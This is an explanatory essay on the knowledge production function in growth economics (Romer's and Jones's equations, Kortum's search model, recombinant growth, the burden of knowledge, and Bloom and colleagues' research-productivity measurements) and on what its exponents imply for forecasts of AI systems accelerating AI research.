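# Are ideas getting harder to find? The knowledge production function and forecasts of AI progress

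## What is a knowledge production function?

A knowledge production function, also called an idea production function, is an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries based on how much effort people put into research and how much they already know. Economists developed it to explain long-run economic growth. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) reported that an hour's work in the United States produced ten times as much value by 1990 as it had a century before, and economists credit better technology with a good part of that rise. For decades, though, their standard model didn't explain why technology improves. In Robert Solow's 1956 version, it improves at a rate that nobody in the economy can influence. The knowledge production function instead treats technology as something researchers make, at a pace that depends on how many of them there are and how hard the next advance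 is.

Economists disagree mostly about how each advance affects the difficulty of the next. A fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady rate indefinitely if each advance leaves the next one as easy as before. If advances get harder, growth slows unless research effort keeps expanding. One exponent in the equation determines which case applies. Its value also matters to people who forecast AI progress, because AI systems have begun to do some of the research that improves AI.

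### Ideas and objects

Growth theorists treat ideas separately from labour and capital because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Labour and capital are rival. A lathe in use in one workshop can't be used next door, and an hour a surgeon spends on one patient can't be spent on another. Charles Jones (2019) gives oral rehydration therapy as an example of a nonrival idea in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Once somebody had worked out the right proportions of minerals, salts and sugar in water, the recipe could save any number of children with diarrhoea without becoming scarcer.

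In Romer's account, technology is nonrival and partly excludable. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, as patents and trade secrets allow for a while. The holder of a patent on a widget can stop competitors from making widgets, but cannot stop them from reading the patent application and learning something that helps them design a different product. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for research, and some of what they learn still ends up in a shared stock of knowledge that later researchers draw on.

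Romer used the example of a hard disk drive to show how nonrivalry affects production. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Suppose instead that the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. With twice the design effort, twice the factories and twice the workers, it would produce three times the original storage capacity. Economists call this constant returns to objects (doubling them doubles output) and increasing returns to objects and ideas together (doubling both more than doubles output).

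This is why ideas can raise living standards in a way that machines alone cannot. To equip every office worker with a computer, an economy has to build one computer per worker, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. Solow had shown that accumulating capital per worker runs into diminishing returns and cannot sustain growth alone. Accumulating ideas can sustain growth, provided new ones keep coming, so economists needed an equation for the rate at which ideas are produced.

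### Stock, flow, growth rate and elasticity

If a town library owns 10,000 books and buys 200 more each year, the 10,000 books are its stock and the 200 are its annual flow. The flow divided by the stock is the growth rate, here 2% a year. If the library keeps buying 200 books a year, after 50 years it will own 20,000 and its growth rate will have fallen to 1%. To keep growing at 2%, it would then have to buy 400 a year. People who argue about whether ideas are getting harder to find often misunderstand each other because they don't distinguish a constant flow of discoveries from a constant growth rate.

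An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a library's budget grows by 1% but it buys only 0.75% more books, because the librarians have to buy more expensive titles, the elasticity of purchases with respect to the budget is 0.75. If the elasticity is 0.75 at every budget size, purchases are proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.75, so the exponent equals the elasticity. Doubling the budget then multiplies purchases by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

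In the knowledge production function, the stock is A, the level of technology, and the flow is dA/dt, the new knowledge that researchers add per year. Research effort is E, which economists measure either as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The growth rate of technology, g, is the flow divided by the stock, (dA/dt)/A.

### Romer's equation

In this notation Romer's equation of 1990 is

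dA/dt = θ · E · A

where θ is a constant for how productive research is. (Romer measured E as human capital, meaning the education and training of the people in research, and A as a count of designs for new goods.) Both elasticities equal 1. With twice the researchers, discoveries arrive twice as fast, and with twice the existing knowledge each researcher also discovers twice as much. Romer compared an engineer of his own day with an equally educated one of a hundred years earlier: the modern engineer gets more done because a century of solved design problems is there to draw on.

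Dividing both sides by A gives

g = θ · E

and the stock of knowledge has dropped out. A constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth without end, and a larger number produces faster growth. If a government subsidy doubles research effort for good, technology grows twice as fast for good. Economists call this link between the size of the research effort and the growth rate a scale effect.

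Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", since it came from giving A an exponent of exactly 1. If knowledge helped researchers less and less as it accumulated, people would leave research for manufacturing and growth would slow. His kind of theory could not settle whether research opportunities were in fact diminishing, which was an empirical question. He chose an exponent of 1 for convenience, and added that recent history offered no evidence of diminishing opportunities. He also held the economy's total human capital fixed, which hid another difficulty. When research effort grows year after year, g = θ · E implies that the growth rate rises without limit.

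### Jones's objection and the general equation

Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the scale effect conflicts with the record of the industrialised economies. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s. On Romer's equation, a fivefold rise in research effort should take growth of 2% a year to 10%, but productivity growth did not rise.

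The mismatch between research effort and growth is just as clear over longer periods. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, growth in the United States averaged 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23% between 1929 and 2007. The gap depends partly on the periods chosen, since growth averaged 2.06% between 1900 and 1950 and 2.16% after 1950. While growth stayed nearly constant, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American research effort has multiplied by 23 since the 1930s. Even economists who reject Jones's remedy mostly accept this evidence. *Growth Without Scale Effects*, an early statement of a rival theory, also starts from the observation that more research in the rich countries of the OECD coincided with stagnant or declining growth.

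Jones kept Romer's framework and let the exponents vary. The general form, which the rest of the literature builds on, is

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^φ

The exponent λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort rises by 1%, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The exponent φ is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when the stock of knowledge rises by 1%. It is positive if earlier discoveries help later ones on balance, and negative if they mainly use up the easy finds. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents equal 1.

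Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

g = θ · E^λ / A^β, with β = 1 − φ

Here β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder as knowledge grows. Jones wrote the equation with φ in his earlier work and later switched to β, and both versions are still used. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods published by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses β and calls the equation the Jones law of motion.

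β can be positive even if researchers make as many discoveries as they used to, or more. Take φ = 0.5, so that β is also 0.5. When the stock of knowledge doubles, each researcher adds about 41% more new knowledge per year than before. But the stock is now 100% larger, so its growth rate falls by about 29%, as in the library example. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. They measure research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Romer's equation treats this ratio as a constant, θ, but they find that it declines in almost every case they examine.

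### Steady growth needs growing effort

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. At what rate can technology grow steadily? In the expression g = θ · E^λ / A^β, θ does not change, so g stays constant only if the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate. When E grows at rate n, E^λ grows at λ · n. When A grows at rate g, A^β grows at β · g. Setting the two equal gives

λ · n = β · g

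and therefore

g = λ · n / β = r · n, where r = λ/β.

The ratio r is called the returns to research. If r is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 2% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

An economy that starts away from this path moves towards it. If technology is growing faster than r · n, then A^β is rising faster than E^λ, so the fraction shrinks and growth slows until the two rates match. If technology is growing more slowly than r · n, the fraction grows and growth speeds up. The growth rate g changes at the proportional rate λ · n − β · g, which is zero exactly when g = r · n. This holds when β is above zero, which Jones thought the evidence supported.

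The long-run growth rate, r · n, depends on neither θ nor the number of researchers. If a government doubles research effort once and then lets it grow at the old rate, growth in technology immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, then gradually returns to r · n. The level of technology ends up permanently higher, by a factor of 2^r, than it would otherwise have been. That gain may well be worth having, but in Romer's equation the same spending would make growth permanently faster.

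Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. It is "endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, and "semi" because, as Jones pointed out in 1995, the long-run growth rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth. Research effort can grow faster than the population for a long time while a rising share of people go into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. So in the very long run n can be no higher than population growth, as long as all researchers are human.

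Jones acknowledges in his 2019 review that many readers will find this surprising and that economists still debate it. He argues that a single country's population is the wrong one to count, because ideas cross borders. This is his answer to the obvious objection that Luxembourg has fewer people than Germany but is not poorer, and that Ghana's population has grown faster than China's but Ghana has not overtaken it. He leaves open the harder question of what happens to growth if the population stops growing and research effort stops growing with it.

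### When research effort stands still

With E constant, the exponent φ decides everything.

If φ is below 1, growth fades. The reasoning takes only a few steps. With effort fixed, g is proportional to 1/A^β, so every 1% added to A lowers g by β%. Since A rises at rate g, the growth rate falls at the proportional rate β · g. That is the same as saying that 1/g increases by β every year, which gives

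g = g0 / (1 + β · g0 · t)

where g0 is the growth rate at the moment effort stopped growing and t is the number of years since. Technology never stops improving, and on this equation it has no ceiling. It improves by ever smaller percentages.

If φ equals exactly 1, then β is zero, the formula reduces to g = g0, and growth continues at a constant exponential rate. Romer's model assumes this case. Any departure from 1, however small, eventually makes growth fade or accelerate.

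If φ is above 1, growth speeds up with no increase in effort, because each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. The denominator in the formula then shrinks to zero after 1/((φ − 1) · g0) years. With φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 1% a year, technology in the equation becomes infinite after 200 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so presumably some limit outside the equation would take effect before then. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this regime self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. They note that estimates of φ for traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are well below 1.

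The fading, steady and accelerating paths all assume that φ stays constant as knowledge grows, but there is no strong reason why it should. Jones compares research to a diamond mine in which rich veins alternate with poor ones. Ideas might come easily for a while and then with difficulty, or the other way round. Cunningham and colleagues similarly caution that acceleration can begin and then stop if the elasticity drops.

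### A worked example

Let research effort grow by n = 4% a year, with λ = 0.75 and β = 3. The growth of effort is close to the 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues calculate for the United States since the 1930s, and β = 3 is roughly the value that Jones's 2019 review gives for the economy as a whole. The value of λ is only an illustration. (Jones's own equation there has no λ, which amounts to setting it at 1, and would turn the same 4% into growth of 1.33%.) Returns to research are r = 0.75/3 = 0.25, and so

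g = 0.25 × 4% = 1% a year.

At that rate, technology takes about 69 years to double, and research effort has to grow sixteenfold over that time. A one-time doubling of effort, on top of the usual 4% growth, would initially raise g from 1% to about 1.7% and eventually leave technology about 19% more advanced than it would have been.

Now suppose research effort stops growing, so the number of researchers stays the same each year. The starting growth rate is g0 = 0.01, so β · g0 = 0.03 and the growth rate after t years is 1% / (1 + 0.03 · t). It halves when 0.03 · t reaches 1, after about 33 years. The next halving takes another 67 years, and the one after that 133.

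| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate of technology | Level of technology (start = 1) | Level if effort had kept growing by 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.5% | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.59 | 2.72 |
| 233 | 0.125% | 2 | 10.3 |

The loss is modest for a generation and very large after two centuries. How soon it becomes large depends on β itself, not just on r. With λ = 0.25 and β = 1, returns to research are still 0.25 and steady growth is still 1% a year, but after effort levels off, growth takes 100 years to halve instead of 33. An economist who has seen only steady growth can work out r from the ratio of the two growth rates, but not β, and so can't tell which of these slowdowns to expect.

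### When the researchers are machines

The researchers in the equation don't have to be human. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by using A for the efficiency of algorithms, which they define as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Erdil and colleagues fit the same equation to the chess program Stockfish, which now needs far less computation to play at a given strength than it did in earlier years.

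Up to now E in such applications has mostly meant people, and the supply of people grows slowly. Human skill is also rival. Romer's example was the ability to add. A person who has it can be in only one place at a time, and teaching it to a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A trained AI model is software, so anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost, although each running copy still needs its own chip. In the September 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. That is a large assumption about the software, but an n of that size is far outside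 anything in the historical record of research effort.

In the worked example, E grew or stopped growing for reasons outside the equation. Once AI systems do the research, a rise in A raises E, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how much research effort each advance adds compared with how much harder it makes the next one. Forecasters therefore want to know λ and β for AI research in particular.

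## What makes new ideas easier or harder to find?

The exponents φ and λ each summarize several processes in laboratories and firms, some of which have opposing effects. Two fields can therefore have the same φ for quite different reasons, and a new research tool might change φ in one field but barely change it in the other.

### Standing on shoulders and fishing out

Old discoveries help later ones because they turn into tools, methods and parts. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) gives two examples. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press, and the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips need inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Other discoveries help mainly as instruments, such as microscopes and X-ray crystallography, which *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) calls "meta technologies",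 meaning technologies for producing new knowledge. Economists call all this help the standing-on-shoulders effect, after Isaac Newton's remark about giants.

Old technologies can help researchers find new ideas for a long time. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, whose patent study Jones cites, found that more than 80% of technologies ever developed are still used in new American patents. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, mentions a less optimistic estimate by Caballero and Jaffe, who inferred from patent citations that each generation of patents had passed on less useful knowledge than the one before. Both can be right, since a technology can stay in use for a century while leading researchers to fewer new ideas.

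The fishing-out effect, by contrast, makes new ideas harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and nobody can discover penicillin twice, so later researchers have to work on what remains.

φ is the net result of the two effects. Suppose that standing on shoulders alone would give the knowledge stock an exponent of 0.6, and fishing out alone would give it −0.4. The effects multiply, so the exponents add, and φ is 0.2. Since that is above 0 but below 1, ideas become easier to find one by one as knowledge accumulates, and harder to find in proportion to what people already know. To keep proportional growth equally easy, standing on shoulders would have to outweigh fishing out by a full 1.0.

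Exponents of 1.2 and −1.0 would also give φ = 0.2, and economists could not distinguish the two cases from growth statistics alone. They have therefore built models of how a single discovery comes about and worked out the value of φ that each model implies.

### Recombining old ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman compares research to plant breeding. An agricultural station cross-pollinates existing varieties to get new ones, and inventors combine existing ideas in much the same way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells one of his examples, in which Thomas Edison conceived of electric lighting for homes by combining his "electric candle", an early light bulb, with the existing system for distributing gas.

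The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. If discoveries rose in proportion to the number of pairs, φ would be about 2, and growth would accelerate even if research effort stayed constant. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. Romer observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set allow more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe.

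Researchers have to test the combinations, though, and most are no good. Suppose a thousand researchers can each test ten pairs of ideas a year. With 200 ideas, they could test every pair in two years. With 2,000 ideas, there are almost two million pairs, and testing them all would take 200 years. At that point, adding more untested pairs doesn't increase the researchers' output. They can discover more only by testing more pairs or choosing better ones. Weitzman therefore concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them.

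His argument explains how standing on shoulders can be very strong in principle without producing runaway growth. Jones finds the argument somewhat disappointing, because once processing limits growth, the enormous number of combinations has almost no effect on the growth rate. The number of combinations also doesn't tell us how good the remaining ones are, which matters a great deal for fishing out.

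### Searching for a new record

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) sought to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. His 1994 working paper derives the core of the answer by modeling research as repeated sampling. Each new idea is a production technique drawn at random from a fixed distribution of quality, and it is worth patenting only if it beats every earlier one.

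The chance that the nth draw sets a record is 1/n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. In Jones's example, if a town's climate isn't changing, each of K days has a 1/K chance of being the hottest. The expected number of records after n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is 2.9 after ten draws, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand. Every tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 records. So a constant flow of patents takes exponentially growing research effort, and Kortum shows that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

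The shape of the distribution does matter for how large each improvement is. A constant flow of patents produces constant percentage growth only if a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however high the old one was. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds quality q is proportional to q^−b, where a larger b means that excellent techniques are rarer.

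From here it is a short step to the general equation. If researchers have made S draws in total, the best technique has a quality of roughly S^(1/b), so reaching technology level A takes a number of draws proportional to A^b. With b = 3, doubling the level of technology raises the required total eightfold, so researchers have to make seven times as many new draws as they have made in all of history up to that point. Since A grows in proportion to S^(1/b), its growth rate is 1/b times the growth rate of S, which is E/S. Replacing S with A^b gives

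g = θ · E / A^b

This is the knowledge production function with λ = 1 and β = b. In this model, β measures how quickly techniques become rarer as they get better. Kortum assumes that b is greater than 1, which is necessary for the distribution to have a finite average, so φ is negative.

To keep the model simple, Kortum's working paper leaves out the "standing on shoulders" effect, in which past discoveries make new ones easier to find. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the distribution that researchers draw ideas from can shift as they learn from earlier work, which would raise φ.

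The evidence for the model was reasonably good in the 1990s. Kortum reports that domestic patent applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s, and that patents granted to residents of France, Germany and Britain were flat between 1952 and 1990, with Japan the exception. His American series excludes patents by foreign inventors, which would give it an upward trend. But the model had trouble fitting all the data at once. When Kortum chose its parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, it predicted a larger research sector than the United States had. When he matched one parameter to econometric estimates of what research contributes, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth. Using later data, Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which contradicts the constant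 flow that Kortum's model predicts.

### Searching among combinations

Jones responds by combining Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. He treats ideas as recipes and lets researchers add ingredients to a cookbook. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes, or about a thousand for ten ingredients and a million for twenty. The economy uses the best recipe in the book.

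So many draws can sustain growth even when excellent recipes are extremely rare. With a bell curve or an exponential distribution, the best of K draws improves only about as fast as the logarithm of K, or more slowly, and Kortum's exponentially growing number of draws would not keep growth going. But the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N itself. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe. The amount of searching that steady growth takes therefore depends on how fast good ideas thin out:

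| How quickly excellent ideas thin out | Search needed for steady exponential growth | Growth model it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely slowly (log-Pareto distribution) | The same number of draws every year | Romer's |
| Slowly (Pareto) | An exponentially growing number of draws | Kortum's |
| Fast (exponential, normal) | All combinations of an exponentially growing number of ingredients | Jones's |
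| Faster still (Gompertz) | Even all those combinations give only linear growth | None of these |

The top row is an argument against Romer's φ = 1. A constant number of researchers can produce steady growth only if spectacular ideas are very common, which implies much more inequality in firm size than economists observe. Jones uses the case to illustrate his method and doesn't consider it realistic.

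His own model separates standing on shoulders from fishing out. Researchers may get better at evaluating ingredients as the cookbook grows, while good recipes become rarer. Suppose that, for a given research effort, they add ingredients at a rate proportional to N^0.5, where N is the number already in the book. Suppose also that recipe quality follows a bell curve, so the quality of the best recipe grows with the square root of N. Then β in the general equation is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Although researchers stand on shoulders here, the effort needed for a given percentage improvement in technology still rises in proportion to the level of technology.

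The model generously assumes that when researchers evaluate a new ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible. The twenty-first ingredient alone creates more than a million new recipes. If testing a recipe takes time, Weitzman's bottleneck returns. The model shows that steady growth is compatible with good ideas being very rare, but only if researchers can screen combinations with almost no effort.

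### The burden of knowledge

Good ideas could also take longer to reach even if they are as plentiful as ever. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. (He and Charles Jones are different economists.) Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend more on teams.

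To test this, he compiled the patent histories of individual American inventors and collected the ages of 55,000 of them. If the burden is real, inventors should be older at their first invention, specialise more and work in larger teams. All three measures rose substantially over time across a wide range of technologies and research settings. Age at first invention is only a proxy for education, and it might also rise because employers demand more credentials than the work needs. That would not obviously explain why teams grew.

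Great achievements show a similar pattern. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) finds that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produce less when young than their counterparts did a century ago, and don't make up for it after middle age. The decline at young ages closely tracks the age at which people finish their doctorates. For example, someone who does research from 30 to 65 instead of from 25 to 65 would lose an eighth of a 40-year career. If ability also peaks early, the loss is greater, because the missing years are among the best.

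In the knowledge production function, the burden of knowledge lowers φ, since a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher less productive. Agrawal and colleagues express this burden as an exponent. If the exponent is one half, a researcher can access the square root of all existing ideas. When there are 100 ideas, she can use 10, or a tenth of them. When there are 10,000, she can use ten times as many, but that is only a hundredth of the total. Fishing out would lower φ too, but while better teaching or a better search engine can lighten the burden of knowledge, neither can replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

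### What happens when more people do research

λ describes the effect of adding researchers at a given moment, with the stock of knowledge unchanged. When λ is 0.5, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Discovery speeds up by 41%, and the average researcher produces 29% less than before. It takes four times the effort to double the rate.

| λ | Rate of discovery after doubling effort | After a tenfold increase in effort |
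|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.25 | 2.38 times | 17.8 times |

Economists call the shortfall of λ from 1 the duplication effect, or stepping on toes, though literal duplication is only one source of it. Suppose 100 discoveries are within reach this year and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. Ten teams make 9.6 different discoveries on average and twenty make 18.2, so doubling the number of teams almost doubles output. A hundred teams make 63 and two hundred make 87, so doubling adds only 37%. λ is 0.93 for the first doubling and 0.45 for the second, even though the researchers are the same. In this example λ depends on how crowded the field is, so an estimate from a small field may be too high for a large one. Teams would duplicate each other's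 work less often if they published their plans.

Openness doesn't prevent duplicated effort in a patent race, because the monopoly granted to the first finisher draws firms to the same target even when they know about their rivals. How much effort they waste depends on the kind of problem. If success is a matter of luck, as in Kortum's model of research as random draws, a second racer halves the expected wait, so its effort isn't wasted. If the work is two years of known steps, five racers will finish at about the same time and produce only one invention.

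Coordination takes time and effort even when everyone works on something different. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of ten contains 45. Teams are also hard to assemble. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, an organiser can form a team only if she has a relationship with every member. If she has an even chance of knowing any given researcher, her chance of knowing everyone she needs is about 3% for five people and about 0.1% for ten. Part of this effect belongs under φ instead, because the burden of knowledge makes teams larger even if the total number of researchers stays the same.

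Newcomers may also be less able than the people already in the profession. Suppose research ability follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, so a few people are far better than the rest, and the profession always recruits the ablest person it doesn't yet employ. Doubling the number of researchers then raises their total ability by 41%, the same effect as a λ of 0.5, even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work. If the exponent is 4, which means talent is more evenly spread, the gain is 68%. Real professions don't recruit strictly in order of ability, so when science opens up to women, or to countries that used to train few scientists, it can grow without recruiting less able people.

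Whether this last effect belongs in λ also depends on how economists measure E. If they count researchers, weaker recruits reduce λ. If they divide research spending by the wage of a researcher of fixed ability, and weaker recruits earn less, E already grows more slowly than the headcount, so λ needs no further adjustment.

Why λ is low matters when the new researchers are copies of an AI model. Adding copies doesn't bring in weaker researchers, as hiring more people can, but a thousand copies may be more likely than a thousand people to have the same idea. Estimates of λ from human research combine both effects, so they could be too low or too high for AI. The section "What could hold back research done by AI?" discusses how many AI researchers can usefully work at once.

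### What the estimates say

Economists' many published estimates of both exponents vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2018) studied the duplication effect because earlier results varied so much that it was hard to tell the true value. Their paper, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, uses a meta-regression, which pools the results of earlier studies to try to explain why they differ.

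The same two economists did this for φ, the size of the spillover from past knowledge, in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018). Their earlier working paper, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), explains that φ is crucial in deciding between two theories of growth. In semi-endogenous growth theory, a research subsidy cannot raise the long-run growth rate, while in the rival Schumpeterian theory it can.

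A related literature measures how much one firm's research raises the productivity of others. According to the meta-analysis *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity*, the average effect is positive but smaller than most narrative reviews report. In evidence with adequate statistical power, it is too small to matter in practice, although it is large among the rich countries of the OECD. This isn't an estimate of φ, because a firm can become more productive by copying a rival's process without making the next discovery easier. But the result is a reason not to assume that the standing-on-shoulders effect is strong everywhere.

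In theoretical work, economists often just choose a value for λ. In their baseline simulation, Bazzichi and colleagues assume that each firm's chance of success falls with the square root of the number of firms, which amounts to λ = 0.5. One of their variants amounts to λ = 0.7. The choice matters because a tenfold increase in the number of firms would triple the rate of discovery in the baseline and quintuple it in the variant.

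### When researchers help one another

The equation allows λ to exceed 1. Researchers who know different things can find combinations that none of them would find alone, and the gain could be large. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, two researchers who each know ten ideas, with no overlap, can each form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations working alone. Together they know twenty ideas and can form 2^20, or more than a million.

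How many additional discoveries this brings depends on s, which might be called search power. It is the percentage by which discoveries increase when the number of available combinations grows by 1%, once that number is large. In the model, a researcher or team with Z combinations makes discoveries in proportion to (Z^s − 1)/s. If s is 0.1, the formula gives 10 for each lone researcher and 30 for the pair, so the pair makes three times as many discoveries as one researcher and 50% more than the two would make separately.

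If s falls to zero, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of Z. Each researcher working alone then scores 6.9 and the pair scores 13.9, so working together no longer has an advantage. The advantage also disappears if both know the same ten ideas. So λ can exceed 1 where researchers have complementary knowledge and an effective way to sift through the combinations. The model doesn't settle whether these gains outweigh duplication across a whole field, which is an empirical question.

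### AI as a search tool

Agrawal and colleagues built this model to study how AI can help human scientists, and they distinguish two kinds of help. Some tools find relevant knowledge in the scientific literature, which was growing by 8–9% a year when they wrote. One of their examples is BenchSci, which extracts information about research compounds from millions of papers. Other tools predict which combinations will work. Atomwise, for instance, used deep learning to pick out promising drug molecules from a vast number of candidates.

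In the model, a tool that finds knowledge increases the share of it that each researcher can use, which raises φ in the long run. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and steady growth becomes permanently 25% faster. A tool that predicts good combinations raises s instead. Growth speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate, but the economy keeps a higher level of knowledge.

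The boost from prediction is temporary because Agrawal and colleagues assume that s declines towards zero as knowledge accumulates. They reason that the number of combinations grows so fast that it must eventually overwhelm any search technology. They also say they chose this assumption to avoid a growth rate that rises without bound. If s settled at any positive value, however small, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether AI's boost to research will fade or lead to explosive growth, because the outcome depends on how s behaves, which the paper assumes and does not measure.

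Bazzichi and colleagues model how far apart the ideas firms combine would be if AI did part of the research. Combining distant fields, such as physics and economics in "econophysics", fails more often than combining neighbouring ones, but a success is worth more and opens more new paths. The model assumes that AI helps most with distant combinations, so one would expect firms to combine more distant ideas as they automate more of their research.

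As AI performs more research tasks, firms at first try more distant combinations. But AI also helps their competitors, and a successful firm keeps its monopoly only until the next innovation displaces it. A distant discovery tends to shorten that monopoly, because it opens new paths that attract rivals. In the baseline simulation, firms reach further until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then move back towards safer combinations, while growth in knowledge keeps rising. In a variant with weaker congestion, where distant discoveries also bring larger gains and open more paths, firms begin to move back at about 25%, and growth peaks at around 70%. These percentages depend on the parameter values chosen for the simulations. Firms don't move back at all if distant discoveries open no more paths than nearby ones do.

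Researchers have only begun to measure how AI changes what scientists study, and the two studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite found different effects. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6%. The adopters may have been more productive even without AI. If the narrowing is real, scientists are writing more papers on fewer topics, and duplication should increase. Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. After its release, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure was previously unknown, so AI seems to have spread scientists across more topics in that field.

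## What did Bloom and colleagues find when they measured research productivity?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how the amount of research needed to achieve a given percentage improvement has changed over the decades. They released *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* as a working paper in 2017, and the *American Economic Review* published it in 2020. As Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the paper is ostensibly a test of some growth models, but it became famous for the simpler finding that technological improvement takes more and more research in one field after another.

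### How to measure research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of an outcome, such as crop yields, divided by research effort. In Romer's equation it is constant. Romer would be right if Bloom and colleagues found it constant in the data too, but if they found that it fell as technology advanced, β would be above zero.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort, which they call the effective number of researchers, by dividing research spending by a skilled wage, the earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a company's research budget rose from $10 million to $100 million while this wage rose from $20,000 to $100,000 a year, its spending would have grown tenfold, but its research effort would only have doubled, from 500 researchers to 1,000.

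Figures for the whole economy can mislead because, in some growth models, an expanding economy spreads its researchers over more products. If 1,000 researchers work on 10 products and later 10,000 work on 100, each product still has 100 researchers and may improve as fast as ever. Total research effort has grown tenfold without speeding up growth, yet no product has become harder to improve. To test this explanation, Bloom and colleagues followed research on the same individual products for several decades.

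### Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding, and it held steady for nearly half a century. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of the major chip makers and their equipment suppliers, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. They included older firms such as Fairchild because omitting them would understate early research and exaggerate the increase.

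By this count, the effective number of researchers was more than 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity fell from 35%/1 = 35% in 1971 to 35%/18 = 1.9% in 2014. That is a fall of 6.8% a year over 43 years, so research productivity in chips halved about every ten years.

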